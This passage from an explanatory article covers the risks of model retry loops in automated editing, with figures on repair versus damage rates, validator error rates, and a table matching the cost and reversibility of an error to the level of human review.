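The source a reviewer checks the edit against seems to matter more. Engineers interviewed for *Who Approved This?* (2026) found reviews useful when reviewers tested a change against outside data, and of little use when reviewers only repeated the automated checks. For the amoxicillin edit, a reviewer could read the doctor's order and type in the duration before seeing the model's version, and a program would then compare the two numbers. None of these studies tested this arrangement, but it prevents the model's answer from influencing the reviewer's.

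### Retries that fix one error and add another

When a check rejects an edit, the wrapper can send it back to the model, which often fixes it. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repeated repair raised all four models' scores on 50 programming problems by 2 to 16 points. One model solved a problem after three failed attempts, but no model solved some of the problems.

A retry can also break something that was correct. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) had models repeatedly repair code that sets up servers and networks, and 24.8% of the repair steps made security worse in some way. When a model later reversed such a mistake, it usually did so in the next step. A loop that stops one step too early can therefore keep a fault that the previous version didn't have.

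Retries are most dangerous when no check has found an error. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models repeatedly search the same programs for bugs, without test results or any memory of earlier changes. With search-and-replace edits and no randomness, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a working program in 29.3% of rounds in runs that started from correct code, but repaired a faulty program in only 2.3% of rounds in runs that started from faulty code. Some runs ended in a cycle in which the model kept adding and removing the same changes.

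Rewriting the whole file did less damage (16.5%) and repaired more (10.1%) than search-and-replace, which is evidence against using search-and-replace as the default for this kind of loop. The comparison is confounded because the search-and-replace prompt also told the model to fix one bug at a time.

An extra round over all edits helps only if

wrong edits × repair rate > correct edits × damage rate.

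Suppose a model goes over the original 1,000 edits again, fixes half of the 60 wrong ones and damages 4% of the 940 correct ones. It fixes 30 and breaks about 38. Because correct edits far outnumber wrong ones, even a low damage rate can outweigh a good repair rate, so the wrapper should retry only the edits that a check has rejected.

Those retries can still add to the errors that remain. The validator caught 10 wrong values, but in general it accepts 64% of wrong values and 98% of right ones. Suppose the model retries until the validator accepts its answer, and each new attempt has a 50% chance of being right. Each attempt then has a 32% chance of being wrong and accepted (0.5 × 0.64) and a 49% chance of being right and accepted (0.5 × 0.98), so about 40% of accepted answers are wrong (0.32 / 0.81). About 4 of the 10 caught errors would be replaced by wrong values that the validator accepts,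 raising the total from 23 to about 27.

A few rules limit the damage:

- Tell the model exactly what is wrong and where. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) found that vague reports led to repairs that spread across files and caused new faults.
- After each attempt, run every check again and compare the result with the original file, not with the previous attempt.
- Keep the last version that passed all the checks. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) uses this kind of rollback when a new change breaks earlier behaviour.
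- Choose the limit on attempts by testing it on one's own edits. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) notes that existing tools usually set theirs arbitrarily.

### Deciding what to delegate

Whether the remaining errors are acceptable depends on how much harm an error would do, whether a validator can compare the edit with the requested result, and whether someone can undo a mistake before it does harm. A saved copy of the old file helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

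| Cost of an error | Validator for the requested result | Reversible in time | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes | Apply edits automatically and audit a sample | Changing the date format in an internal list |
| Low | Yes | No | Apply edits that pass, and send the rest to a person | Updating order numbers in customer emails |
| Low | No | Yes | Enforce a narrow scope, keep old versions and audit a sample | Rewording an internal help page |
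| Low | No | No | Have a person read the final version | Shortening a newsletter before it goes out |
| High | Yes | Yes | Apply edits that pass in stages, and watch for problems | Changing well-tested code for a small group of users first |
| High | Yes | No | Require both the validator and a person's approval | Changing a prescription when the order is structured data |
| High | No | Yes | Let the model draft, and have a person compare every change with the request | Revising a contract before anyone signs it |
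| High | No | No | Don't delegate the edit | Changing insulin instructions from a free-text note as the patient leaves |

In the last case, a model can still find the passages that may need to change, while a person writes the new text.

Edits to one kind of file can belong to several rows. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) sorts changes to server and network setups by type and risk. Under its exploratory criteria, agents can handle modifications to existing setups, but new setups and extensions need targeted review. Roughly a quarter of the agents' migrations and removals might destroy resources that hold data, so those changes need a person's approval even when routine modifications don't.

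People who edit without a model also make errors. In the study of discharge notes, the model's drafts left out six items, and physicians writing by hand left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes. Before ruling out a model, it makes sense to audit a sample of edits that people made without one.

Changing the process can move an edit to a safer row. Holding outgoing emails for an hour gives someone time to catch a mistake. If doctors enter the length of a medication course in a structured field, a validator can check it, and an ordinary program instead of a model can update the medication list.
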